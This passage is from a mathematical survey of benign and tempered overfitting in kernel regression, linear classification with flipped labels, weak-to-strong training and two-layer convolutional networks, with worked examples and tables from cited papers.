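for any k below n with R_k above n. In the running example with n = 1,000, ten spikes and 100,000 bulk directions, this bound is 1.03, and it is the same for all three bulk eigenvalues. At ε = 0.1 the interpolator loses 83% of the signal's variance, and yet the best nonnegative ridge penalty could reduce its test error by at most 3%. The loss there comes from the spectrum.

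### Dependent features

The general risk formula assumes independent features, but the features of real kernels are dependent. In one dimension, for example, they may be sines and cosines of a single number. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, 2024) examines how much this dependence matters.

They first proved the tempered and catastrophic results under weaker assumptions. The features must be independent and sub-Gaussian but need not be Gaussian, and their number must be finite and at least a constant multiple of n. With power-law decay, the excess risk stays between two positive constants. With exponential decay, it grows at least linearly in n.

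The assumption that the features are independent is harder to drop. Fitting noise can do great harm if the kernel matrix, whose entries are K(xᵢ, xⱼ), has a very small eigenvalue. With a power-law spectrum and independent features, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order nλₙ. With dependent features, Cheng and colleagues can prove only that it is at least nλₙ times a random factor that may tend to zero. In their experiments with sine and cosine features, the smallest eigenvalue did collapse.

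They then interpolated noisy data on the unit disk with two kernels that they describe as having power-law spectra. The error of the Laplace kernel stayed bounded, while that of a ReLU tangent kernel grew with n. They conclude that the eigenvalues alone do not decide the outcome, and that Mallinar and colleagues may be too optimistic about power laws. However, Mallinar and colleagues' claim about the ReLU kernel was for inputs on a sphere, so the experiment is evidence against the general rule more than against that claim. A very small eigenvalue does not always lead to catastrophic overfitting. With Gaussian inputs on a line, the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplace kernel matrix also fell sharply, but the test error stayed bounded.

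For the Laplace kernel on a line, the formula correctly predicts tempered overfitting but overstates the excess risk by 50%. With many training points, the kernel's interpolator approaches straight-line interpolation between neighbouring labels. At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, the prediction contains noise of variance σ²[(1 − u)² + u²], which averages to 2σ²/3. The formula gives σ², because α = 2.

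There is more reason to trust the formula in higher dimensions. Zhou and colleagues point to several experiments in which it closely predicts kernel regression on real data. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, August 2026) proves that the formula's relative error vanishes for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs when the dimension and the sample size grow together. The features in this case are dependent. Dependence between features is therefore mainly a problem in low dimension, although it may also be a problem for some high-dimensional data.

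### Fixed dimension and growing dimension

The outcome for a given kernel can change if the input dimension d grows with n. When inputs are uniform on a sphere and the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, its features are polynomials. There are on the order of d^m polynomials of degree m, all with the same eigenvalue. Suppose n grows like d^1.5. Zhou and colleagues count the polynomials of degree 0 and 1 as spikes, so k is of order d and k/n tends to zero. The higher-degree polynomials form the bulk, and R_k is at least of order d², so n/R_k also tends to zero. The label noise therefore becomes harmless, but not for the same kind of kernel with a power-law spectrum in fixed dimension.

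But the interpolator learns only the constant and linear parts of the true function, so its test error tends to σ² plus the variance of the function's components of degree 2 or more. By the definition of Mallinar and colleagues, this overfitting would be tempered, although noise contributes nothing to the excess error. When n is of order d², the degree-2 eigenvalues all lie near κ, and the noise error peaks. It peaks again when n is near d³, and so on, so the risk curve descends several times.

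Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, so Rizzi and colleagues let the eigenvalues of the input covariance decay as j^(−a) and analyzed a polynomial kernel on such inputs. Each kernel eigenvalue of degree m is roughly a product of m input eigenvalues.

If a is between 0 and 1, the noise error still peaks when n is of order d, d², d³ and so on, but the peaks become lower as a grows and disappear as a approaches 1. This fits the power-law result above, in which the noise error vanishes at the boundary α = 1. If the target depends mostly on the leading input directions, the kernel also needs fewer examples to learn the signal. It learns the target's degree-m part once n exceeds roughly d^(m(1−a)), instead of d^m. For a = 0.25, it starts to learn quadratic terms at d^1.5 examples. The sample sizes at which the kernel learns new terms no longer coincide with the peaks in noise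 error.

If a is greater than 1, most of the input variance lies in a few directions, and adding dimensions hardly changes the problem. Without a penalty, the noise error then stays at a constant level as the sample size grows, so overfitting is tempered, but with a fixed ridge penalty the error vanishes.

A kernel that changes with n can also make overfitting benign in a fixed low dimension. *Mind the spikes* (2023) shows that this is possible if and only if the fitted function has large enough derivatives. The "spikes" in its title are sharp bumps in the fitted function around the training points, not large eigenvalues of a covariance, and they are closer to what this field calls the bulk. Adding a very narrow bump of height c to a smooth kernel adds c to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, as a flat bulk with trace c would. The smooth part can then fit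 the signal while the bumps fit the noise. The paper constructs a sequence of such "spiky-smooth" kernels that fits noisy data exactly and still converges at the best possible rate.

The width of these bumps affects whether overfitting is harmful. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a 2025 result that Nadaraya–Watson smoothers, which predict a weighted average of the training labels, can be benign, tempered or catastrophic depending on a single parameter that controls how local the weights are.

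### Which eigenvalues matter most

In practice nobody knows the covariance exactly, and it may change between datasets or during training. Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, asked which changes to the spectrum can turn benign overfitting into something worse. They write the noise error as σ²v/(1 − v), where v = D/n. Their theorems are about this formula, so they apply to an actual interpolator only where the formula is accurate.

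The eigenvalues near κ affect v most. If a direction has learned fraction s, a small relative change in its eigenvalue changes v by at most 2s(1 − s)/n times that relative change. This factor is 0.5/n when the eigenvalue equals κ and about 0.02/n when it is a hundred times κ or a hundredth of it. In the running example with ε = 0.0001, every spike is about a hundred times κ and every bulk eigenvalue about a hundredth of it, so modest errors in any of them barely change v.

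Large changes to the covariance are also harmless if they affect few directions. Changing it along k directions, by any amount, moves v by at most 3k/n. Even a spike with an eigenvalue of a million uses at most one of the n units of learning. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 200 examples and 4,000 equal eigenvalues. They replaced k of the eigenvalues with values between 10 and 1,000,000 and fitted the minimum-norm interpolator. The change in v was about k/n and stopped growing once the new eigenvalues were large.

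Small changes to many directions can do real damage. Their example has one spike with eigenvalue 1 and n² bulk directions with eigenvalue 1/n². The bulk trace is 1, κ is about 1/n, and overfitting is benign. Now raise n of the bulk eigenvalues from 1/n² to 1/n. No eigenvalue changes by more than 1/n, and only one bulk direction in n is affected, so by the usual measures the two covariance matrices become indistinguishable as n grows. But the n raised eigenvalues are now close to κ. Writing κ = K/n, the equation for κ becomes

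1/(1 + K) + 1/K = 1,

where the first term comes from the raised directions and the second from the rest of the bulk. The solution is the golden ratio, K ≈ 1.618. The raised directions give v = 1/(1 + K)² ≈ 0.146, and the noise error is about 0.171σ² for every large n. So a change that vanishes in size has turned benign overfitting into tempered overfitting.

A simulation with n = 240 and 57,600 dimensions gave v = 0.151, compared with 0.148 from the formula at that size. An accurate estimate of the covariance matrix as a whole is therefore not enough to tell whether overfitting will be benign. The check requires counting the estimated eigenvalues near κ and comparing that count with n.

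Laitinen Imanov and colleagues also tried features from real images. They passed 1,797 pictures of handwritten digits through 3,000 random ReLU units, trained on 300 pictures at a time, and rescaled chosen eigendirections. The simulated v was 0.56 before any rescaling.

| Change to the features | Formula's v | Simulated v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.560 |
| Five largest directions × 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.562 |
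| 300 directions below κ × 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.727 |
| Twenty largest directions × 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.775 |

The first three rows agree with the theory. Amplifying 300 weak directions, as many as there are training examples, raises the noise error from about 1.3σ² to 2.7σ². This happens even though the relative change in the covariance is much smaller than when the top five directions are amplified.

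The last row contradicts the formula, which predicts that amplifying the twenty strongest directions should hardly matter because they are already far above κ. The simulated noise error instead rises to about 3.4σ². The spectrum near κ is almost unchanged, so no theory that uses only the eigenvalues could have predicted this rise. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues attribute the rise to dependence between the strong and weak directions of real images, which the Gaussian approximation leaves out.

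## Classification with flipped labels

In regression a prediction must have the right size, but in two-class classification only its sign matters. If the effective ridge shrinks every prediction to a tenth of its proper size, the squared error is close to that of always predicting zero, but every sign is still correct. Sign errors come from contamination, the spurious coefficients that the fit puts on other directions. A heavily shrunk signal is therefore enough for classification if the contamination is even smaller.

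Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, turned this comparison into a formula. Let the inputs be Gaussian, and let the correct label be the sign of x₁, the input's coordinate along one spike, rescaled to variance 1. A linear model's prediction at a new input then has the form

A·x₁ + B·g,

where A is the survival, B is the contamination and g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x₁. The sign is wrong when g/x₁ is below −A/B. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has a Cauchy distribution, so

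classification error = 1/2 − arctan(A/B)/π.

When the regression target is x₁ itself, the excess risk is (1 − A)² + B². This is small only when A is near 1 and B is near 0, whereas the classification error is small whenever the ratio A/B is large. A ratio of 1 gives a classification error of 25%, and a ratio of 10 gives 3%.

The training labels are now +1 or −1, and no linear model can reproduce a sign function. The closest linear function to the sign of x₁ is √(2/π)·x₁, or about 0.80x₁. The remainder has variance 0.36 and acts like label noise even when every label is correct. Randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the linear part by 1 − 2η. The factors √(2/π) and 1 − 2η are fixed positive numbers, so they raise the error at a given n but do not change whether it tends to zero.

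Suppose the labels in the running example are the correct signs of one spike coordinate. The risk formulas for regression then imply classification errors of about 3% at ε = 0.0001, 6% at ε = 0.01 and 29% at ε = 0.1. In regression, the same three versions of the example lost 0.01%, 25% and 83% of the signal's variance.

### The bi-level model

To separate the two tasks cleanly, Muthukumar and colleagues used a spiked covariance with three exponents:

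- The number of features is d = n^p, with p > 1.
- The number of spikes is k = n^r, with r < 1.
- The spikes' share of the total variance is a = n^(−q), with q between 0 and p − r.

Each spike has eigenvalue ad/k, each bulk direction has eigenvalue (1 − a)d/(d − k), and the eigenvalues add up to d. A larger q means weaker spikes. The bulk always has many more than n directions, so noise alone never makes overfitting harmful in this model, and any failure comes from lost signal.

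The effective ridge κ is about d/n, so the ratio of a spike to κ is about n^(1−q−r). If q is below 1 − r, this ratio grows and the interpolator learns the spikes completely. If q is above 1 − r, the survival shrinks to zero like n^(1−q−r). The contamination from the bulk also shrinks, like √(n/d) = n^(−(p−1)/2). The other spikes contribute about √(k/n) times the survival, which is always negligible in the limit. Comparing the rates for the survival and the bulk contamination gives the three regimes that the paper proves.

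| Range of q | Regression, excess risk tends to | Classification, error tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − r | Zero | Zero |
| Between 1 − r and 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | The null risk | Zero |
| Above 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | The null risk | 1/2 |

The middle regime gets wider as p grows, because more bulk directions dilute the contamination. Regression succeeds if the spikes exceed the bulk eigenvalue by much more than d/n, and classification succeeds if they exceed it by much more than √(d/n). The second condition has the same order as the threshold at which a spike becomes visible in the sample spectrum. A spike not far above that threshold can therefore help classification, although the interpolator recovers its coefficient only when the spike is much larger.

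One of the paper's experiments has n = 529, d = 12,167 and k = 23, so p = 3/2 and r = 1/2. For these exponents, the middle regime runs from q = 0.5 to q = 0.75. At q = 0.6, the spikes hold 2.3% of the variance. The eigenvalue is 12.3 for each spike and 0.98 for each bulk direction, and κ is 21.8. The table uses the risk formulas for regression to compare this point with a much larger problem that has the same exponents. Classification error means disagreement with the correct label, not the flipped one.

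| n | d | Learned fraction of a spike | Regression error, share of null risk | Classification error, correct training labels | Classification error, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 | 12,167 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 18% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 5.6% | 7.3% |

More data makes regression worse and classification better. Both trends are slow, because the survival falls like n^(−0.1) and the contamination like n^(−0.25).

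The theorem assumes that the true direction lies entirely in the spikes. All spikes in the bi-level model have the same eigenvalue, so we can assume without loss of generality that the direction lies along a single spike. If part of the direction were in the bulk, the interpolator would lose that part, and the error would level off above zero. Muthukumar and colleagues state that their results do not extend to kernels.

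### When the support vector machine interpolates

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, not squared error. On linearly separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), the shortest coefficient vector b that satisfies yᵢ(xᵢ·b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The minimum-norm interpolator satisfies these constraints with equality, but it is not always the shortest vector that satisfies them.

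The interpolator is a weighted sum of the training inputs with weights eᵢ/T, where eᵢ is the residual that the ridge fit on the spikes leaves for the bulk to fit. The SVM is also a weighted sum of the training inputs, but each weight must be zero or have the same sign as its label. The interpolator and the SVM therefore coincide if every residual has the same sign as its label, which holds as long as the spike part of the fit never overshoots a label. When the bulk shrinks the spike part to well below 1, the residuals stay close to the labels, and every training point becomes a support vector.

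Muthukumar and colleagues proved that this happens in the bi-level model with high probability if p > 2 and q > 3/2 − r. These conditions exclude the regime where regression succeeds but overlap with the middle regime, and in the overlap the SVM classifies well although regression fails. The theorem is conservative, because in the experiment with n = 529 all points became support vectors once q reached about 0.7, where neither condition holds. At q = 0.6 the two solutions need not coincide exactly, but their plotted test errors are nearly identical over the whole range of q.

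Muthukumar and colleagues' results also undermine a common explanation of why SVMs predict well, which is their large margin (the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training points). They increased the number of features in two models, one with equal eigenvalues and one in which every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden variable. The margin grew in both, and a standard error bound based on the margin behaved almost the same in both. But the classification error rose in the model with equal eigenvalues and fell in the model with noisy copies.

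### Two clusters with a general covariance

In the bi-level model the label is a function of the input. Another common model picks a label y, either +1 or −1, and then draws the input from a cluster centred at yμ with covariance Σ. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) analyses this model for a general Σ, with each training label flipped independently with probability η.

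For a coefficient vector w, the quantity that controls the error is

z = μ·w / √(wᵀΣw).

Here z is the distance from a cluster's centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations of the cluster along w. For Gaussian clusters, the probability of misclassifying a new input is exactly Φ(−z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The w that minimizes this probability is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ.

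With correct labels, the minimum-norm interpolator behaves like (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ plus a noise vector that does not depend on μ. Along spikes far above κ, the first term is the optimal rescaling of μ, which the paper calls "recovering the geometry". Along the bulk, it is simply proportional to μ. If μ is too short, the noise vector dominates and the classifier does little better than chance.

Flipped labels can change the solution vector w drastically. Tsigler and colleagues show that w becomes the sum of two perpendicular parts, one that fits the flips and one that is the solution for correct labels multiplied by a random number. This number is near 1 − 2η when μ is short. As μ gets longer, the number becomes about as likely to be negative as positive, and the part that fits the flips becomes the larger one. The product μ·w still hardly changes, because the part that fits the flips also overlaps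 with μ, and the two overlaps largely cancel. Tsigler and colleagues derive this cancellation algebraically but leave an intuitive explanation open.

For isotropic clusters (Σ = I) with d much larger than n, the argument about spikes and bulk supplies one. Let m = μ·w be the prediction at the centre of the positive cluster. A coefficient along μ that produces m has squared length m²/|μ|². The within-cluster noise must then fit what m leaves over in the labels, which costs another (1 − 2(1 − 2η)m + m²)/κ, with κ = d/n. Minimising the total gives

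m = (1 − 2η)·|μ|²/(|μ|² + κ).

The cluster centre acts as a spike with eigenvalue |μ|², and flips shrink its coefficient by the factor 1 − 2η, however the rest of the vector is arranged. Substituting m back gives

1/z² ≈ [4η(1 − η)/κ + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/|μ|² + κ/|μ|⁴] / (1 − 2η)².

The term κ/|μ|⁴ comes from the error in estimating the direction of μ from n examples. The term with 1/|μ|² comes mainly from the overlap of the clusters, which no classifier can avoid. The term 4η(1 − η)/κ comes from fitting the flipped labels and does not depend on μ. For n = 1,000 and d = 100,000 (κ = 100), the values of z are as follows.

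| \|μ\|² | Best possible z | Interpolator, correct labels | Interpolator, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 13 |

In the top row, the interpolator misclassifies 17% of new inputs after training on correct labels and 23% after training with flipped labels, whereas the best classifier misclassifies 0.08%. In the lower rows, the flips limit z to about 13, however far apart the clusters are. The error at z = 13 is negligible for Gaussian clusters, but the limit can matter with heavier tails or fewer dimensions per example.

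### What the general theorem requires

With flipped labels, Tsigler and colleagues prove that z exceeds any chosen constant C, with probability close to 1, under three conditions on Gaussian data when η is below a small constant:

- The number of spikes k is much smaller than n.
- Both effective ranks of the bulk, r_k and R_k, are much larger than n.
- The cluster centre is long enough. The sum N = Σⱼ μⱼ²/(λⱼ + κ) must be at least 1 and must be large compared with √V and √S, where V is the regression noise error for σ² = 1 and S = Σⱼ λⱼμⱼ²/(λⱼ + κ)².

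The first two conditions are those of Bartlett and colleagues for regression. When μ is very long, the lower bound on z becomes a constant divided by √V, so the classifier succeeds whenever label noise would do little harm in regression. The condition N ≥ 1 is a simplification. With isotropic clusters it means |μ|² ≥ d/n, but the more detailed theorem behind it requires only that |μ|² be much larger than √(d/n), which agrees with the formula above.

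The third condition does not restrict the direction of μ. In regression, the interpolator loses any signal that lies in the bulk, but in this classification setting μ can lie wholly in the bulk and the error can still be arbitrarily small. This is because a long μ shifts the inputs and so creates a direction of large variance along μ.

For correct labels the paper proves upper and lower bounds on z that agree up to constants. For flipped labels it proves only the lower bound, so it does not show that the three conditions are necessary. The authors expect this bound to be tight when η is a fixed constant but not when η is small. The isotropic formula supports this: at η = 0.001, the factor that multiplies √V is 0.40 in their bound and 0.06 in the formula. In the bi-level model, their bounds also cannot distinguish perfect classification from a constant error rate below one half, because the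 constants are unspecified.

The matching bounds for correct labels imply that once the bulk has a high effective rank, a larger ridge penalty cannot improve z by more than a constant factor and can make it worse. Suppose μ has equal components along two spikes with eigenvalues 100 and 1. A penalty large enough to dominate both spikes prevents the optimal rescaling and makes z about five times smaller. Tsigler and colleagues also construct cases where the best penalty is negative.

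### Weaker assumptions on the inputs

Most earlier results on this model required the whole covariance to act as a bulk, with no strong spikes. For flipped labels, they covered only nearly isotropic clusters with |μ|² well below d/n. Chatterji and Long showed in 2021 that the excess error is then at most about exp(−b|μ|⁴/d) for a constant b, provided d exceeds n² by a logarithmic factor. The bound of Tsigler and colleagues replaces |μ|⁴/d with n|μ|⁴/d. With n = 1,000, d = 10⁸ and |μ|² = 1,000, this raises the exponent from 0.01 to 10, up to constants, which makes an otherwise vacuous bound useful.

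*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) drops the assumption of light tails. The inputs need only slightly more than two finite moments, and a random factor may make some inputs much longer than others. The within-cluster parts of the training inputs must still be nearly perpendicular to one another and to μ. Under these conditions, the paper bounds the excess error of the SVM by a multiple of the three terms in the isotropic formula. It also proves lower bounds in more specialised settings, which show that the ceiling caused by flips is real.

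For isotropic clusters, overfitting is benign if |μ| is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4) and d is large enough. If we assume only four finite moments and inputs of similar length, d has to be at least of order n³, or about a billion for 1,000 examples. For Gaussian noise with bounded covariance eigenvalues, d much larger than n² is enough, and Hashimoto and colleagues prove that in that case overfitting is not benign when |μ| is at most of order (d/n)^(1/4). Tsigler and colleagues need only d much larger than n and allow spikes, but their results for flipped labels cover a smaller range of η.

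Label flips make it easier to show that the SVM and the interpolator are the same when the clusters are far apart. With correct labels, m approaches 1 and each training point leaves a residual near zero, so a slight overlap with other inputs can give a residual the wrong sign and make the two solutions differ. Hashimoto and colleagues handle that case with a separate geometric argument. With flips, m stays near 1 − 2η, so correctly labelled points leave a residual of about 2η. The two solutions are then the same however far apart the clusters are, provided the overlaps are small compared with η.

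The classifiers so far have no intercept. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, adds one by appending the constant 1 to every input. This shared coordinate makes all training inputs overlap slightly, so the proof needs a larger total variance tr(Σ), at least of order n² even in the most favourable case. Label flips multiply this requirement by 1/η. For isotropic clusters, the earlier conditions already imply the requirement, so the intercept changes nothing. Kondo acknowledges that for other covariances the extra requirement may come from the proof technique.

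### Training on a weaker model's labels

Random flips are the simplest kind of label error. When the labels come from another model, the errors follow a rule that a sufficiently flexible learner could copy. Burns and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, as a stand-in for humans supervising more capable AI systems. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from the much smaller GPT-2 recovered most of the performance of training on human labels on standard language tasks, but not on chess puzzles or reward modelling. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) gives a spiked model in which the strong learner succeeds even though the weak one is barely better than chance.

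Both models are minimum-norm interpolators with bi-level covariances. The weak model's features are a subset of the strong model's, and its spikes stand out less from the other eigenvalues. The weak model trains on n correct labels and then labels m = n^u new inputs, with u > 1. The strong model fits these m labels exactly. It could represent the weak model's rule, so its architecture doesn't prevent it from copying the weak model's errors.

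The strong model's covariance spectrum keeps the weak model's wrong labels from doing harm. The weak model's rule has a small component along the true direction, which is a spike for the strong model, while most of the rest lies in the strong model's bulk. The strong model keeps a much larger share of the spike component than of the bulk component, and a large number m of weak labels offsets the low accuracy of each one.

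For example, let n = 100. The weak model has 10,000 features, one of them a spike with eigenvalue 5, and the strong model has a million features with a spike of eigenvalue 60. All bulk eigenvalues are 1. The survival and contamination estimates give the following accuracies:

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 correct | 62% |
| Strong | 100 correct | 64% |
| Strong | 10,000 from the weak model | 77% |

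In the limit of large n, the separation becomes complete. With exponents p, q and r for the strong model, and q′ and r′ for the weak one, Wu and Sahai prove that the strong model's error tends to zero if

u > q′ + r′ − min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)},

as long as m is not too large. Below this threshold, by their theorem, the strong model stays at chance as well. That half of the result looks less secure. The threshold does not depend on the weak model's number of features, although the accuracy of its labels does, and the estimates behind the table suggest that fewer weak labels can be enough.

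In simulations with n = 50, the strong model's accuracy rose gradually with m. Wu and Sahai attribute this partly to the small sample and argue that a sharp transition also requires the true direction to coincide with a spike. This rarely happens with real targets, and when it doesn't, the accuracy would move between intermediate levels. They also expect that if the weak model's errors lay along directions of intermediate eigenvalue in the strong model's features, the strong model would learn to imitate those errors given enough weak labels.

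## Neural networks: learned signal and memorised noise

The models so far use fixed features, whose covariance determines what an exact fit recovers. A neural network changes its features as it trains, so no fixed covariance determines its test error. Many proofs about networks instead assume that random inputs contain a known signal and track how gradient descent changes the weights.

### A signal patch and a noise patch

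In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) modelled images in which only one part is relevant to the class. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch, in a random position, is yμ, where μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is a Gaussian noise vector ξ with variance σ_p² in every direction perpendicular to μ, which is separate from any label noise. Only the signal patch helps classify new inputs. But when d exceeds the number of training examples n, the noise patches of those examples are linearly independent, so a network can also fit every training label from the noise patches alone.

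The network has 2m filters, which are weight vectors of length d, half for class +1 and half for class −1. Each filter w computes φ(w·patch) for both patches, where φ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q > 2. The output is the average over the positive filters minus the average over the negative ones. Gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from small random weights and updates only the filters.

Each gradient is a combination of μ and the training noise patches. After any number of steps a filter therefore has the form

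w = w₀ ± γ·μ/|μ|² + ρ₁·ξ₁/|ξ₁|² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/|ξₙ|²,

where w₀ is its starting value and the sign is that of its class. The *signal coefficient* γ measures how strongly the filter has learned to respond to the signal. The *noise coefficient* ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised the noise patch of example i. The minimum-norm interpolator is a weighted sum of the training inputs for the same reason.

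### Which coefficient grows first

Let gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))), where f(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i. This number is about 1/2 at the start and falls to zero as the network fits the example. With step size h, one step of gradient descent adds

- (h/nm)·|μ|²·Σᵢ gᵢφ′(w·yᵢμ) to γ, and
- (h/nm)·|ξᵢ|²·gᵢφ′(w·ξᵢ) to ρᵢ, if the filter belongs to the class yᵢ.

All n examples contribute to γ, but only example i contributes to ρᵢ. However, a noise patch has squared length about σ_p²d, which is usually much larger than |μ|².

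Because φ′(z) is proportional to z^(q−1) with q > 2, a coefficient stays small for a long time and then rises abruptly. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the growth rate and to the starting response raised to the power q − 2. If σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, a filter's starting response is about σ₀|μ| to the signal and σ₀σ_p√d to a noise patch. The waiting times are then in the ratio of |μ|^(−q) for the signal to n(σ_p√d)^(−q) for the noise. The signal comes first if

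n·SNR^q ≫ 1, where SNR = |μ|/(σ_p√d).

Suppose n = 1,000 and q = 3. If the signal patch is a fifth as long as a noise patch, the signal coefficient starts growing rapidly about eight times sooner than the noise coefficients. If it is a twentieth as long, the noise coefficients start growing rapidly eight times sooner. Whichever coefficients grow first fit the labels, and the factors gᵢ then shrink before the others have changed much.

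Cao and colleagues prove both outcomes, up to logarithmic factors. In each case the training loss falls to any chosen ε. Above the threshold, the test loss is at most about 6ε and the noise coefficients remain near zero. Below it, the network memorises the noise patches and barely learns the signal, and its test loss stays above a positive constant.

For q = 3, the theorem requires the dimension d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴. With 1,000 examples, n⁴ is already 10¹², before multiplying by the factor m⁴ for the filters.

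The training labels are also all correct, so above the threshold the network has no errors to fit. Cao and colleagues remark that flipping some labels would not change their main message. But it would change the mechanism, because the signal patch of a flipped example points to the class opposite its label. To fit that example, the network has to use the example's noise patch, so the noise coefficients cannot all stay near zero.

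### Plain ReLU and flipped labels

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a result that includes this kind of memorisation. They flip each label with probability η and use the standard ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(0, z). They also drop the requirement that the noise be perpendicular to μ.

The slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1, so growth does not accelerate and neither kind of coefficient can leave the other behind. Kou and colleagues show that the ratio between the signal coefficient and the sum of the noise coefficients keeps the same order throughout training:

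γ/(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ) ≈ |μ|²/(σ_p²d).

To fit every example, the network needs noise coefficients of order 1, so γ is about n|μ|²/(σ_p²d). On a new input, the noise patch overlaps each memorised patch by about σ_p²√d with a random sign, compared with a squared length of σ_p²d. Together the n memorised patches produce a response of about √(n/d). The signal is larger than this if

n|μ|⁴ ≫ σ_p⁴d.

This is the threshold in their theorem. Above it, the test error against noisy labels is at most η + exp(−n|μ|⁴/(Cσ_p⁴d)), where η is the lowest achievable error and C is a constant. Below it, the error is at least η + 0.1. Linear classifiers on isotropic clusters have the same threshold.

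Their conditions keep the signal coefficient below 1, so the network fits every training example, correct or flipped, mainly through its noise patch. With n = 1,000, d = 10 million, σ_p = 1 and |μ|² = 1,000, for example, these estimates put the response on a new input at about 0.1 from the signal and 0.01 from the memorised patches. The signal is weak but ten times as strong as the noise, as in the regime where linear classification succeeds and regression fails. On the same inputs, the activation with q = 3 would give n·SNR³ = 0.001, and the noise coefficients would grow large long before the signal coefficient. Whether memorisation is harmful therefore depends on the activation function as well as the data.

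Kou and colleagues prove that γ keeps growing despite the flipped labels if η is below some constant. Correct examples increase γ and flipped ones decrease it, each in proportion to gᵢ. The flipped examples could outweigh the correct majority if they remained poorly fitted, because their gᵢ would stay large. But a poorly fitted example has a larger gradient and catches up, so the gᵢ of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other.

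The simulations used n = 20 training examples, 10% flipped labels and noise variance 1. With |μ| = 5 and d = 100, the training loss went to zero and the test error reached 10%, the lowest possible. The theorem requires d to be larger than n² by logarithmic factors, but d was only a quarter of n² here, so this condition is not necessary.

### How nearly perpendicular the inputs must be

The requirement d ≫ n² comes from a worst case. The inner product of two noise patches is about 1/√d of their squared length in size. If all n of these inner products had the same sign, they would add up to about n/√d, which is small only if d ≫ n². With random signs they add up to about √(n/d), so d ≫ n is enough.

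Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, proved a result that holds when d is at least a constant multiple of n. Their inputs are single vectors instead of two patches, a share g of each input's squared length is signal, and k of the n labels are wrong. They use a leaky ReLU, which has slope α instead of 0 for negative inputs, and train with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. They require only that the singular values of the matrix of noise vectors lie between two positive constants, instead of bounding each overlap. This requirement is similar to the condition on the bulk's Gram matrix in regression.

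The proof compares how long the weights must be to fit the data with and without the signal. A linear classifier that uses the signal for the correct examples and noise for the k examples with flipped labels has squared length of order 1/g + k. Karhadkar and colleagues show that gradient descent finds weights at most a constant factor longer than the shortest linear solution, after adjusting for the number of neurons. If the network had hardly used the signal, it would have needed weights with squared length of order n to fit all n examples using noise. That exceeds the bound when k is much smaller than n and g is at least of order 1/k.

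The test error then lies between exp(−Cd/(αk)) and exp(−cα²d/k) for constants C and c, provided k is not too small. When d is proportional to n, the error is a constant, possibly small, and it vanishes only if d/k grows. Flipped labels limit the accuracy of linear classifiers on isotropic clusters in the same way.

Karhadkar and colleagues also prove that the error is at least 1/8 if g is at most of order 1/d. Their results do not cover g between 1/d and 1/k, and this range contains the threshold of Kou and colleagues, which corresponds to g of about 1/√(nd).

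Even d ≥ n is a strong requirement. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so d is far below n, and further still below n², which is 2.5 billion. The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues requires that a linear classifier can fit the flipped labels, which is generally impossible with so few dimensions.

### Noise with an uneven spectrum

The noise in these models has the same variance in every direction. Suppose instead that it has covariance Σ. The squared length of a noise patch is then about tr Σ, the sum of the eigenvalues, and two independent patches overlap by about √(tr Σ²), the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Repeating the estimate for plain ReLU gives a signal response of n|μ|²/tr Σ and a noise response of √(n·tr Σ²)/tr Σ. The trace cancels from the comparison, and the condition for benign overfitting becomes

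n|μ|⁴ ≫ tr Σ².

For isotropic noise, tr Σ² is σ_p⁴d, as before. In terms of the effective rank R₀ = (tr Σ)²/tr Σ², the condition is n·R₀·|μ|⁴ ≫ (tr Σ)². For a given total noise variance tr Σ, the signal can be weaker if the noise spreads over more directions.

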